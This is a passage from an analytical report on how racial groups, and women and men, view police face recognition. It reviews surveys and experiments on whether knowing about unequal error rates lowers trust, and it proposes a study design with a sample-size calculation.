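Black adults distrusted some users of the technology less than white adults did. Thirty-four percent of Black adults distrusted technology companies to use it responsibly, compared with 55 percent of white adults. For advertisers, the figures were 52 and 73 percent. Excluding people who had heard nothing about the technology does not reverse this pattern. If Black adults simply thought the software worked badly, they should have been warier of companies too.

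Pew also asked half the sample whether it was acceptable for police to use face recognition to look for security threats in public spaces. Sixty-four percent of white, 55 percent of Latino and 47 percent of Black adults said yes. Black and white adults differed less in how many called it unacceptable, at 17 and 13 percent. Most of the gap in acceptance between them arose because more Black adults were unsure or had not heard of the technology.

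Seventy-three percent of all adults thought facial recognition software was at least somewhat effective at identifying individuals. White adults were more likely to think so than Black or Latino adults, though part of that difference again comes from people who had heard nothing about the technology.

### What people expect the police to do

In November 2021 Pew ran a larger survey of 10,260 adults and asked more detailed questions about police use. The table combines results for the three groups from Pew's *How Black Americans view the use of face recognition technology by police*.

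| If police use became widespread | White | Latino | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policing would become fairer | 36% | 40% | 22% |
| Police would definitely monitor Black and Hispanic neighbourhoods much more often than others | 18% | 37% | 48% |
| Police would definitely make more false arrests | 11% | 19% | 28% |
| Letting people without criminal records opt out of databases would make it more acceptable | 45% | 47% | 35% |
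| Scanning people at public protests is acceptable | 63% | 57% | 60% |

Twenty-nine percent of Black adults thought facial recognition would make policing less fair, and about half thought it would make no difference. Forty percent called widespread police use a good idea for society, 30 percent called it a bad idea and 30 percent were unsure, compared with 46, 27 and 27 percent of all adults. Black adults therefore differed much less from the country as a whole in their overall opinion than in their predictions about particular neighbourhoods.

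The groups nearly agreed about protests, even though critics of face recognition often warn about its use there. The question did not describe the protest, so respondents may have pictured very different crowds. Fifty-two percent of Black adults accepted scanning people as they enter large events such as concerts, compared with 63 percent of all adults. Only 26 percent of Black adults and 31 percent of all adults found it acceptable for police to scan pedestrians.

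The groups also largely agreed about arrests. Pew Research Center's *AI and Human Enhancement* found that 70 percent of all adults, and 74 percent of Black adults, said a face recognition match should not be good enough evidence for an arrest if there was a small chance the program was wrong. Most Americans therefore supported something close to the rule that a federal judge applied in Osorio's case five years later.

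Pew asked about three safeguards: training officers in how the systems make errors, telling people which events and places police scan, and the opt-out in the table. Training was the most popular, with 64 percent of all adults saying it would make police use more acceptable. For each safeguard, Black adults were less likely than white or Latino adults to say this. Their answers make more sense if many of them doubt that police would put the training into practice than if their main worry is inaccurate software. People worried mainly about inaccurate software should find training officers to recognise its errors at least as appealing as anyone else does.

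The question about false arrests comes closest to measuring concern about wrong matches, but a person might expect more false arrests either because the software confuses Black faces or because officers will not check its suggestions. Both failures contributed to the wrongful arrests described earlier.

### A survey that found no racial gap

Matthew Kugler, a law professor at Northwestern University, got a very different result a year later in *Public Perceptions Can Guide Regulation of Public Facial Recognition* (2023). He asked 958 American adults how comfortable they were with fifteen government uses of facial recognition, on a scale from 1 (very uncomfortable) to 4 (very comfortable). More than 78 percent were comfortable with police searching driving licence photos to identify a murder suspect, and nearly 72 percent with a search for a car thief. Fewer than 40 percent were comfortable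 with a city identifying people at a political rally.

Kugler averaged each person's fifteen ratings and used regression, which estimates the effect of one characteristic while holding others constant. Race, Latino ethnicity and sex had no significant effect on comfort. The same was true when Kugler analysed only the four scenarios about police investigations. Better-educated people were slightly more comfortable. A belief that people should respect and obey authority had a larger effect than education.

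The conflict with Pew most likely comes from the wording. Pew asked whether the police would use the technology responsibly. Most of Kugler's police scenarios described a responsible use, in which a detective had a picture of someone suspected of a particular crime and searched for a name. A Black respondent who expects police to monitor Black neighbourhoods more closely can still be comfortable with a search for a murderer. Pew's 2021 results fit this explanation, because they show a 30-point gap between Black and white adults on neighbourhood monitoring and almost none on protests.

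Wording probably isn't the whole explanation. Pew's 2019 question about security threats also described a use of facial recognition, and the responses showed a 17-point gap. But that question didn't mention a crime or a suspect, so the police would decide who counted as a threat.

Sample size may also partly explain why Kugler found no significant effect. The sample matched the census on race and ethnicity, which implies roughly 115 Black and 160 Latino adults. The regression would very probably have detected a Black–white gap as large as Pew's in 2019, but it could easily have missed one of about six points, the difference between Black adults and all adults on whether police use is a good idea. The result is therefore evidence against a large gap in comfort among people like those in the sample, though a small gap remains possible.

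Statistical controls are a weaker explanation for the difference between Pew's and Kugler's results. Pew's figures are simple percentages, while Kugler controlled for education and region, and later also for political party and attitudes to authority. If Black and white respondents differ on these factors, adjusting for them could hide part of a gap. But race was already statistically insignificant before Kugler added party and attitudes to authority, and education and region alone are unlikely to account for a gap as large as Pew's.

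The samples also differed because Pew recruits most of its panel from randomly chosen home addresses, whereas Kugler used an online survey company whose members had signed up to take surveys. Americans who deeply distrust surveillance may be less willing to sign up with such a company. Kugler also cites work by Bernard Chao and colleagues that did find Black Americans more sensitive about privacy when police were involved, but found no such effect for Latino people.

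In *Facial Recognition Technology in Policing*, Miethe, Dudinskaya and colleagues (2025) found that support in a national sample of American adults depended on whether people thought the technology improved public safety and on their worries about privacy. The effect of those worries varied with the kind of policing and with how much a person trusted the police. Smith notes that earlier Pew surveys had found warm feelings towards the police to be especially common among white Americans. Some racial gap in support for police face recognition would therefore be likely even if the software made no errors.

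In August 2025, 48 percent of registered U.S. voters supported face recognition in general, up from 42 percent in 2019, according to Morning Consult's *Americans Have Grown More Comfortable With Facial Recognition Tech* (2025). White voters were among the groups whose support rose most, along with Republicans, young people and voters from richer households. This suggests that the racial gap has not closed and may have widened. However, the poll measured support for the technology, not trust in the police, and its sample excluded immigrants who are not citizens.

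### Latino respondents

In Pew's results, how Latino adults compared with Black and white adults varied by question. On whether face recognition will make policing fairer and whether an opt-out would help, Latino adults answered like white adults or slightly more favourably. The share who expected more monitoring of Black and Hispanic neighbourhoods was 19 points higher among Latino adults than among white adults, and 11 points lower than among Black adults. Many Latino adults apparently expect the technology both to improve policing and to increase surveillance of their neighbourhoods.

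Part of the difference between Latino and white adults may come from how people use the answer scale. Pew Research Center asked about six possible outcomes, including good ones such as finding missing people and solving crimes faster. Latino adults were more likely than white adults to answer "definitely" for all six. Some of them may have preferred stronger answers, or expected the technology to have larger effects of every kind. Their higher figure for false arrests is therefore weaker evidence of distrust than if they had answered "definitely" only for the harmful outcomes.

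The 2019 figure of 56 percent for Latino adults is also imprecise, with a margin of error of 5.5 points. The margin for white adults was 2.2 points, which gives a margin of about 6 points for the difference between the two groups. The measured difference was 5 points, so the survey does not establish that Latino adults trusted the police less than white adults did. It does show that Latino adults trusted the police more than Black adults did, since that difference was 13 points with a margin of about 8.

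Language also limits what the survey can show about Latino people. Pew offered it in English and Spanish, but Smith notes that the Latino members of its panel were mostly born in the United States and spoke English. Pew gave immigrants' answers more weight to match their share of the population. This cannot correct for differences between immigrants who join an English-speaking panel and those who would only answer in Spanish. The sample probably misses many people who have the most reason to worry about immigration enforcement.

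Pew surveyed only 319 Latino people, too few for reliable figures on separate national origins or on immigrants without legal status. It also counted Latino people of any race as Hispanic rather than as Black or white, so its groups do not match those in the mugshot tests.

Both Pew surveys predate the current debate over Immigration and Customs Enforcement's use of face recognition. Latino adults' trust may have changed since then, and their answers could depend on whether a question is about local police or immigration agents.

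### What people believe about accuracy

People can only react to unequal error rates if they know or suspect that the rates are unequal. *Public attitudes towards the use of automatic facial recognition technology* (Ritchie, Cartledge and colleagues, 2021) asked more than 3,000 people in Britain, Australia and the United States about this. The survey ran from late December 2019 to late January 2020, just after NIST published its finding of large demographic gaps.

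About 74 percent thought the technology was accurate at finding the right person in a database. Forty-nine percent of Americans and 37 percent of Britons said it was equally accurate for people of different ethnicities, the most common answer in both countries. In Australia the most common answer was "I don't know", at 36 percent. Some people were clearly still unaware of the disparities weeks after the largest official study of them.

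Yet most people said they would object to unequal accuracy. Only 37 percent agreed with using the technology if it worked better for white people than for others. Even fewer (25 percent) agreed with making it less accurate for white people to close the gap, although 41 percent of Americans did. Some participants may have accepted face recognition because they wrongly believed it worked equally well for everyone. But people often react less strongly to a real product than they predict in a survey about a hypothetical one.

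The participants in all three countries were mostly volunteers from online work and research sites, so they were not a random sample of the public. Ritchie and colleagues also sorted them only into white and non-white, which put Black, Latino and Asian Americans in one group. The survey is therefore useful for learning what participants believed but of little use for comparing Black, Latino and white people.

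Participants who did not trust the police, the government or companies to use the technology responsibly chose their reasons from a list, and the most common reason in every country was fear that someone would misuse their data. But focus groups in Britain and Australia brought up racial bias before the moderators asked about it, and participants said they had seen it in the news.

Research by the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, had similar results. Forty-nine percent of respondents believed that face recognition might work less well for some demographic groups. However, the strongest predictors of discomfort were concerns about civil liberties, privacy and police relying too heavily on the technology. The last concern is partly about errors, since relying too heavily on a match does most harm when the match is wrong.

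### British surveys by ethnicity

The Home Office's *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* (2025) describes a survey of a random sample of 3,920 people in England and Wales, with extra invitations to ethnic minorities. The sample included 207 Black and 497 Asian people. Respondents answered in January 2025, eleven months before the government published the survey and, on the same day, disclosed the racial gap in the Home Office's database software.

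Overall, 64 percent supported police use of face recognition and 11 percent opposed it. White respondents were significantly more likely than others to support it, and Black respondents were significantly more likely to oppose it. Asian respondents were more likely to say that police should never use live face recognition to find suspects. Ethnic minority respondents were also more likely to say they would avoid, or consider avoiding, a place where police were using it.

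Trust in the police made a large difference:

| Trust in the police | Support police use of face recognition |
|---|---|
| Completely | 81% |
| Somewhat | 72% |
| Not very much | 46% |
| Not at all | 30% |

Even among people with no trust in the police, opponents were a minority, at 39 percent.

Black respondents were also more likely to have heard a lot or a fair amount about police use of face recognition. News about bias could have made Black people oppose it, but people who come into contact with the police more often may also both hear more about police technology and like it less. The survey did not ask what respondents had heard. The researchers warn that other factors may explain the differences between groups.

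Given a list of possible concerns, 20 percent of respondents chose bias, 49 percent chose false identification and 68 percent chose misuse or hacking. The figure for bias is far below the ICO's 49 percent, but the questions were different. People may believe that the technology works less well for certain groups without worrying about it themselves, especially if they do not belong to one of those groups.

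In January 2026, after the disclosure, Kay Ritchie and Katie Gray asked 1,001 people in England and Wales some of the questions from the earlier international survey. The University of Reading reports that about 55 percent trusted the police to use face recognition responsibly, down from 63 percent in 2020. Comfort with police using it to search for people on watchlists stayed at almost 80 percent, and support for its use in criminal investigations barely changed.

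The disclosure the month before may not have caused the fall. The two surveys were six years apart, and anything that damaged confidence in the police during that time could have lowered the figure. The first survey also covered the whole United Kingdom. The comparison is for the public as a whole, so it does not show whether trust fell further among Black and Asian people, as it should have if news of the bias was the cause.

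Ritchie and Gray also wrote that the systems now in use in Britain are not less accurate for non-white faces. This is hard to reconcile with the racial gap that the National Physical Laboratory found in the national database's software. Even someone who follows the subject closely could believe either claim.

Other British polls from 2026 found both support and worry. Ipsos' *Public back the use of facial recognition for safer streets* reports public backing in a February poll of 970 adults. In an Opinium poll, 61 percent of respondents feared that errors could wrongly implicate them in an incident, according to GB News' *Three in five Britons fear being wrongly caught*. Big Brother Watch's *Londoners increasingly sceptical of facial recognition technology* (2026) cites an 8 percent rise in scepticism in London within a year. These headline figures also cover the population as a whole, so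 they don't show how Black Britons reacted to the news.

### Women and men

Women have higher false match rates than men in most tests, but surveys do not show that they consistently distrust face recognition more. Pew Research Center's *U.S. women more concerned than men about some AI developments* (2022) reports that 31 percent of women in the United States were unsure whether police use was a good or bad idea, compared with 22 percent of men. Women were also less likely to have heard at least a little about it (74 percent, compared with 86 percent of men). In the 2019 survey, men were more likely than women to think the technology effective at identifying people.

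The differences between women and men may have little to do with face recognition. In the 2021 survey, women were warier than men of several kinds of AI, including driverless cars, and 22 percent of women thought a program could consistently make fair decisions in complex situations, compared with 38 percent of men. Kugler found no significant difference between women and men in comfort with government use of face recognition.

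In Britain the pattern is often reversed. In the Home Office survey, men were more likely than women to oppose police use of facial recognition, but also more likely to accept officers photographing someone on the street to check their identity. In Scotland, 77 percent of women and 67 percent of men supported police using technology in public places to recognise wanted people, up from 69 and 61 percent in 2021, according to Biometric Update's *Scottish public support the use of biometrics in policing*. The researchers suggested that women may feel safer with the technology in use.

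Women are not clearly more opposed than men to police use of facial recognition, although they face more false matches. Since women do not share Black people's history with the police, this suggests that experience of policing, rather than high error rates alone, explains the racial gap. The evidence is weak, however, because few women may know that error rates differ by sex. In the survey by Ritchie and colleagues, half of the Americans thought the technology was equally accurate for both sexes, and the most common answer across the three countries was "I don't know".

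### Knowledge of the errors or experience of policing

Clare Garvie, a privacy expert at Georgetown Law, attributed the concern among people of colour to over-policing, which makes them the most likely to encounter the technology, according to Axios' *How AI police surveillance treats people of color* (2019). The surveys fit that explanation well. Black adults were less distrustful than white adults of companies that might use the same kind of software, and the largest racial gaps concerned police behaviour.

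Knowledge of the error rates could also explain why respondents' trust depends on who uses face recognition. A false match by an advertiser shows someone the wrong advertisement, while a false match by the police can put an innocent person in jail. A Black respondent who knows that face recognition makes more mistakes with Black faces might therefore trust advertisers to use it but distrust the police.

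Survey questions about how much people have heard about face recognition do not show whether knowing about its errors affects trust. In Pew's 2019 survey, 40 percent of those who had heard a lot about the technology thought it very effective at identifying people, compared with 18 percent of those who had heard a little. In 2021, people who had heard a lot about police use were more likely than others to call it a bad idea. The questions in the two surveys differed slightly, but together the results suggest that people who have heard a lot may oppose police use because they think the technology works, not because they think it fails. A person could also have heard a lot about face recognition from phone advertisements and nothing about false matches.

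A better survey would ask respondents whether error rates differ between groups, which groups have more false matches, and how often the police have stopped the respondents themselves. Researchers could then check whether Black and white people with similar experiences of the police still differ in trust, and whether people who know about the disparities trust the technology less. It would still be uncertain whether knowing about the disparities lowers trust, because people who already distrust the police may pay more attention to news about police mistakes.

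## Experiments that tell people about the disparities

Surveys cannot show whether knowing about unequal error rates lowers trust, because people who already distrust the police may pay more attention to news about police mistakes. An experiment can avoid this problem by randomly choosing half of a large sample to read about the disparities. Both halves will then contain about the same share of people who already distrusted the police, so any later difference in trust that is too large to be due to chance must come from what people read.

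Even a clear effect would not by itself explain the gap in trust between Black and white adults. Knowledge widens that gap only if more Black people than white people have it, or if it lowers Black people's trust by more:

contribution to the gap = (share of Black people who know × their fall in trust) − (share of white people who know × their fall in trust)

To show how much knowing about the disparities contributes to the racial gap in trust, an experiment has to compare racial groups and not just report an average effect. In a hypothetical case where 50 percent of Black adults and 30 percent of white adults know about the disparities, and knowing lowers trust by 10 percentage points in both groups, knowledge would account for 5 − 3 = 2 points of the 18-point gap that Pew measured in 2019. If knowing lowered trust by 20 points among Black adults and 5 among white adults, it would account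 for 8.5 points.

### Three ways knowledge could lower trust

People who learn about the disparities may conclude that the software is less accurate overall, whether or not they care which groups the errors affect. In a poll reported by Security Magazine, support for police using face recognition to find suspects rose with the accuracy stated in the question. People of any racial group could react this way.

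People may also fear being misidentified themselves. A Black woman who hears that the software often confuses Black women has a reason to worry, while a white man may feel safer than before. This fear would lower trust mainly among the groups with more false matches, so it could widen the racial gap in trust.

People may also judge that unequal errors are unfair, whoever suffers from them. White people could react this way as strongly as Black people, in which case everyone's trust would fall and the gap in trust between them would stay the same. All three reactions could happen at once, even in one person.

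### Kugler's test of good and bad news

Kugler ran the closest experiment on face recognition itself in January 2023, three months after his survey on comfort with government uses. He randomly assigned 608 American adults to read one of three short descriptions of the technology, all of them true. One group read that it is highly accurate with good photos and that NIST had confirmed it was improving over time.

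The other two groups read that algorithms still struggled with poor photos and had particular problems identifying women and ethnic minorities. One of these groups also read that NIST had found continuing trouble with false negatives (missed matches), while the other read the same about false positives (false matches). Everyone had to spend at least 20 seconds on the page.

Participants then picked NIST's finding from four options, with the description still in front of them. Among those who had read the good news, 73.6 percent answered correctly, compared with 39.1 percent of those who had read about missed matches and 59.3 percent of those who had read about false matches. Most mistakes in the two bad-news groups came from confusing the two kinds of error. More than 70 percent of each of these groups picked one of the two negative findings, so most people understood that the software had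 problems, but many did not understand whether it was missing the right person or naming the wrong one.

The descriptions strongly affected people's opinions of the technology. Only 3 percent of those who read good news about it called it "not very effective", compared with 24 percent of those who read about missed matches and 26 percent of those who read about false matches. The descriptions had much less effect on people's comfort with five government uses. The table gives eta squared, the share of the variation in people's answers that the descriptions explain.

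| What participants rated | Eta squared |
|---|---|
| How effective the technology is | 0.114 |
| Comfort with scanning a marathon crowd for people with outstanding warrants | 0.034 |
| Comfort with identifying a car thief | 0.027 |
| Comfort with scanning an airport for security threats | 0.026 |
| Comfort with searching a city's cameras for a missing child | 0.019 |
| Comfort with checking people who enter a high school | 0.017 |

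If the two bad-news groups answered alike, these values imply that both were about 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations less comfortable than the good-news group. The corresponding difference in perceived effectiveness was nearly 0.8. A standard deviation measures how widely answers spread, and on Kugler's four-point comfort scale it was probably about one point. False matches caused slightly more discomfort than missed matches in two of the five cases. Most participants stayed comfortable with most of the uses, and Kugler concludes that even convincing people of serious flaws would not make them reject the technology altogether.

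The effect of the bad news alone was probably smaller than these figures, because Kugler compared it with good news rather than a neutral description. People in his earlier survey, who had read nothing about accuracy, generally gave answers between those of the good-news and bad-news groups, so the good news may have raised comfort while the bad news lowered it. The comparison with the earlier survey is only suggestive, because the two samples came from different survey companies.

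The experiment also cannot show whether anyone reacted to the disparity. Both negative descriptions combined it with general inaccuracy, so a participant might have become less comfortable after reading about blurry photos and ignored the words about women and minorities. To isolate the disparity, Kugler would have needed a group that read only about the general problems.

Kugler does not report the effects by race, although participants stated their race before reading the descriptions. About 126 were Black and 62 were Hispanic, divided among the three descriptions. By a rough calculation, a sample like this would reliably reveal a difference between Black and white participants' reactions only if the difference were at least about 0.6 standard deviations, which is larger than the average reaction. Kugler's statement that comfort did not depend on race is based on his earlier survey, not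 on responses to these descriptions.

### Unfairness that harms somebody else

An experiment on a financial app separated the effect of a disparity from the effect of general inaccuracy. In *Disparate Impact Diminishes Consumer Trust Even for Advantaged Users*, Draws, Szlávik and colleagues (2021) told 489 people about a fictional "AI Advisor" that recommends savings and investments to bank customers. Everyone first read that users' balances grew by an average of 20 percent a year, compared with 10 percent for other customers. Participants then saw separate figures for men and women, which the researchers varied at random while keeping the average at 20 percent.

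| Version | Men's yearly gain | Women's yearly gain | Participants who no longer wanted to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 20% | 20% | 1 of 124 |
| Little bias | 25% | 15% | 9 of 121 |
| Strong bias | 30% | 10% | 23 of 121 |
| Extreme bias | 35% | 5% | 16 of 122 |

Before and after seeing these figures, participants rated whether the advisor could be trusted to make correct recommendations. Trust tended to fall as the gap grew, but only the extreme version differed significantly from the equal one. In the extreme version, women would have done better without the advisor. More people gave up on the advisor in the strong version than in the extreme one, though that difference could easily be due to chance.

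Women expected less benefit for themselves as the gap widened, while men's expectations did not change. Yet men lost about as much trust as women. The difference in lost trust was not significant (p = 0.096), and the data favored equal losses over unequal ones by a factor of about 3.6, which is moderate evidence.

Fear of a personal loss cannot explain why the men lost trust. They may have thought the advisor unfair, worried about their wives and daughters (a possibility that Draws and colleagues raise), or taken the gap as a sign that the software was badly made. The researchers asked about *correct* recommendations, so a man who answered "no" could have been doubting the software's accuracy rather than objecting on moral grounds.

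The method would work well for face recognition, since researchers could keep the overall error rate fixed and vary only the gap between groups. The result is less transferable, partly because a suspect cannot decline a police search the way a customer can decline a financial advisor. White people might also react less strongly to a racial gap than these men did to a gender gap, because nearly every man has women in his family, while many white Americans have no close Black relatives.

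*Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in settings closer to policing, one on hiring and one on bail, with 1,193 Americans in total. Participants read about an algorithm that favoured historically privileged groups, favoured historically disadvantaged groups, or treated everyone equally. A control group read nothing about how the algorithm treated groups. The researchers never named the groups, but about 82 percent of participants mentioned racial minorities when asked who was marginalized.

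In both experiments, people trusted the discriminatory algorithm less than the one that treated everyone equally. White and non-white participants did not differ detectably in their ratings of the discriminatory algorithm. They differed only on the bail algorithm that favoured disadvantaged groups, with non-white participants trusting it more. These results are consistent with the idea that people of all races object to unfairness, and they provide no evidence that learning about discrimination widens the racial gap in trust.

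But the experiments could easily have missed a moderate difference. In each experiment, roughly 100 white and 50 non-white people rated each type of algorithm, enough to reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more. "Non-white" also combined Black, Asian and other participants, so the results are little help in understanding Latino people's views. And these algorithms had an explicit rule favouring one group over another. A face recognition system makes more mistakes with some faces without any such rule, which people may find easier to excuse.

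Some participants also read that hiring or bail decisions had long been unfair to disadvantaged groups. This did not significantly affect their ratings of any of the algorithms. People who know about discrimination in policing may therefore not automatically apply that knowledge to a particular piece of software.

### Courts and police technology

Only one of these experiments has large, equal groups of Black, Hispanic and white people, and it is about judges. Fine, Berthelot and Marsh (2025) recruited 1,800 Americans, about 600 from each group, for *Public Perceptions of Judges' Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making*. Half read about bail and half about sentencing. In each case the judge relied on personal expertise, an AI tool, or both.

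People rated the legitimacy of judges at 3.32 out of 5 when the judge used only expertise, 3.24 when the judge also used AI, and 3.14 when the judge relied on AI alone. Race did not significantly change this pattern. Ratings of fairness also fell as the judge relied more on AI. Race's influence on this drop in fairness ratings differed significantly between bail and sentencing decisions, but it was not significant when the two were taken together (p = 0.087).

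Black participants gave a higher average legitimacy rating (3.30) than white (3.21) or Hispanic (3.19) participants. Fine and colleagues suggest that Black people may be more open to AI in court because they see it as a way to limit biased judges. The explanation is plausible, but these averages include ratings of the judge who used no AI, so Black participants may have given higher ratings to all the judges. Participants who believed that judges trusted AI tended to trust it more themselves, especially if they were Black. This doesn't show cause and effect, because the researchers did not randomly assign that belief.

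The experiment gives reason not to assume that a group with less trust in the justice system will always react worse to its technology. None of the descriptions mentioned a disparity, so the experiment does not show how people react when they know about one. A judge who weighs a recommendation in open court may also seem more accountable than a detective who runs a search in private.

Two experiments on police technology are closer to this subject but also omitted error rates. Anna Gunderson of the University of Texas at Austin varied the kind of AI that police used and whether a public or private body sponsored it. Respondents, particularly white and Republican ones, supported face recognition more than AI tools in general. This racial difference is in which tool people prefer, and many respondents may have known nothing about face recognition's errors.

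Schiff, Schiff and colleagues, in *Institutional factors driving citizen perceptions of AI in government*, surveyed 4,200 American adults about predictive policing and about software that reviews cases for police misconduct. Respondents strongly preferred AI use by their local sheriff to use by the FBI. Some evidence suggested that Black Americans were less supportive of predictive policing. Concerns about whether the agency had the skills and resources to use the tool properly made no detectable difference. If people react as little to evidence that officers cannot check a facial recognition match properly, news of unequal errors may affect their trust less than campaigners expect or police fear.

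### Bias that people see for themselves

Most people see evidence of bias in the news, but some may notice it while using a product. *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (2025) describes three experiments with 769 people and a prototype that reads emotions from faces. According to Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data*, the training photos used only white faces for happy emotions and only Black faces for unhappy ones. Participants generally failed to notice. They judged whether the software was biased by its performance, not by its training photos. But Black participants perceived more bias when all the unhappy faces were Black.

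In an experiment with 597 people, *Communicating and combating algorithmic bias* (2024) found that pointing out racial diversity in the training photos, or among the workers who labeled them, made users expect fairer results and trust the system more. This trust could be misplaced, because the experiments on training data described earlier showed that diverse photos don't guarantee equal error rates. When the system's performance was unbiased, inviting users to give feedback made it seem less usable to white participants.

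Chen and Sundar (2023) showed 430 people a classification system whose training data was labeled well or poorly. Good labels made the data seem more credible, which raised trust, but not when the system performed worse for one race. According to Penn State, participants who thought the performance was biased trusted the system less, but were no less interested in using it in future. People may therefore keep using a product they trust less, which is one reason to measure trust and acceptance separately.

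These experiments apply only partly to police facial recognition. Reading an expression is a different task from recognising a person. The participants could also watch the software make mistakes, whereas hardly anyone sees the results of a police search. Members of the public have to rely on what the police, journalists or campaigners report, and may doubt all of them.

*The Cycle of Bias* (Overbye-Thompson, 2023) compared how people with darker and lighter skin use image recognition, including phone unlocking, social media tagging and the sensors in soap dispensers. People with darker skin were more likely to encounter bias, yet they rated the technology as more useful and less complicated, and used it more. They were also more likely to adapt it to their own purposes, perhaps to get around its failures.

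This is a comparison between existing groups, not an experiment in which people were told about the disparities. People with darker and lighter skin may differ in age, income or interest in technology, and any of these could affect how much they use facial recognition. A phone that fails to recognise its owner has also missed a match rather than made a false one. The finding is a good reason not to assume that bias always reduces use, but it is poor evidence about trust in police searches.

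### Why high awareness and low trust prove little

Talukdar and Salmani (2026) surveyed 100 students at a Canadian university for *AI, Bias, and Inclusion*. Agreement averaged 76.7 percent across three questions about awareness of bias and 19.5 percent across four questions about trust and comfort. Their central finding is this 57.2-point difference, which they call the awareness–trust gap. It might seem to suggest that students distrust AI because they know it is biased.

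Subtracting one average from the other cannot show this, because the result doesn't depend on whether the aware students are the distrustful ones. Suppose, in round numbers, that 77 of 100 students know about bias and 20 trust AI. The same totals fit very different patterns:

| Possible relationship | Aware students who trust AI | Unaware students who trust AI |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness goes with less trust | 5 of 77 (6%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
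| Awareness makes almost no difference | 15 of 77 (19%) | 5 of 23 (22%) |
| Awareness goes with more trust | 20 of 77 (26%) | 0 of 23 (0%) |

The gap is 57 points in every row. To choose between the rows, the researchers would have to compare trust in AI between students who knew about its biases and students who did not. Even if those who knew trusted AI less, they might have been suspicious of it before they learned about its biases. The researchers did not randomly assign students to learn about bias, and they had no comparison group that had not learned about it.

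The questions also measured different things. Students could object to an AI job interview because they would rather talk to a person, even if they never thought about bias. One of the four "trust" questions asked whether organisations follow frameworks for equity, diversity and inclusion, which is a belief about organisations rather than software. The sample was 71 percent male and came from one university, but a larger and more varied sample would not fix the problem of cause and effect.

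### The experiment nobody has published

No published experiment appears to have told Black, Latino and white people the false match rates for their own groups and compared how their trust changed. Kugler studied the most similar technology, and Draws and colleagues used the most similar method. A study that combined the two could randomly assign people to read one of five descriptions of a fictional police search system. For each description, the table gives the system's false matches per 10,000 searches for people who are not in the database, assuming an equal number of searches from each group.

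| Description | White | Black | Latino | East Asian | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rates | – | – | – | – | – |
| Overall rate only | – | – | – | – | 20 |
| Equal rates | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| East Asian gap | 10 | 10 | 10 | 50 | 20 |
| Black and Latino gap | 10 | 30 | 30 | 10 | 20 |

The Black and Latino rates are the same so that any difference between those two groups' reactions does not come from reading different numbers. (Real systems may have lower false match rates for Latino people than for Black people.) At the end, the researchers would tell all participants that the system was invented and explain what tests of real products have found.

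All four descriptions that include a rate give the same overall rate, so people who care only about general accuracy should react the same way to each. They might trust the system more than people who read no rate, since 20 in 10,000 may be lower than they expected. People who object to unfairness should trust it less after reading about either gap than after reading about equal rates. This would include white participants, although their own risk would be half as high.

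If participants fear for themselves, the comparison between the two gaps should show it. When the gap affects Black and Latino people instead of East Asian people, a Black participant's own error rate rises from 10 to 30, while a white participant's stays at 10. If trust falls more among Black participants than among white ones, personal risk is a likely reason, though loyalty to one's own group could have the same effect. To help tell the two apart, researchers could ask participants how likely they think the system is to misidentify them.

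Some participants will already believe that face recognition makes more mistakes with Black faces. Reading about the disparity would teach them little, so their trust might not change even if that belief had lowered it years earlier. The description with equal error rates would tell them something new. If belief in unequal errors causes much of the racial gap in trust, believing this description should raise Black participants' trust more than white participants'. If participants believe it and the gap in trust stays the same, the cause is probably something else, such as their experience of the police.

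Participants should answer separate questions about the software's accuracy, the police's likely conduct and the acceptability of particular uses. Researchers should also ask about trust in the police, past police stops and beliefs about error rates, preferably a few weeks before the experiment so that these questions don't influence how people read the description. A follow-up a month later would show whether the effect lasts.

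The description must make clear that the errors are false matches, because many of Kugler's participants confused them with missed matches. It should also avoid figures from other tasks. Overbye-Thompson's thesis, for instance, quotes the 34.7 percent error rate from gender classification as a rate for face recognition. The main analysis should keep people who fail the comprehension check, because dropping them could leave different kinds of people in each group, which random assignment is meant to prevent.

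**How many people.** The study needs a large sample because it has to detect a difference between two differences: the change in trust among Black participants minus the change among white participants. Four averages go into that comparison, and each has its own sampling error. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, the number needed in each racial group for each description is

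n = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where d is the difference between the groups' reactions in standard deviations. On a yes-or-no question that splits people about evenly, a d of 0.2 means that trust falls by 10 percentage points more in one group than in the other.

| Difference to detect (d) | On a yes-or-no question | People per racial group and description | Total with two descriptions | Total with all five |
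|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 20 points | 196 | about 1,200 | about 2,900 |
| 0.3 | 15 points | 349 | about 2,100 | about 5,200 |
| 0.2 | 10 points | 784 | about 4,700 | about 11,800 |
| 0.1 | 5 points | 3,136 | about 18,800 | about 47,000 |

Fine and colleagues had about 200 people from each group for each kind of judge, enough to detect only differences of at least 0.4 standard deviations. Kugler's descriptions changed comfort by 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations on average, so a difference between racial groups is likely to be smaller. A target of 0.2 is more realistic. A version with only the equal rates and the Black and Latino gap would need about 4,700 people to detect a difference that small, which is slightly more than Schiff and colleagues surveyed.

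A third of the participants should come from each racial group, because a sample that mirrored the population would include too few Black and Latino people. Researchers would also need to offer the study in Spanish and decide in advance how to count people who are both Black and Latino. Asking about trust both before and after telling participants about the disparities could halve the required sample, to about 2,400 people for the smaller version and about 6,000 for the full one, if the two answers correlate at about 0.7.
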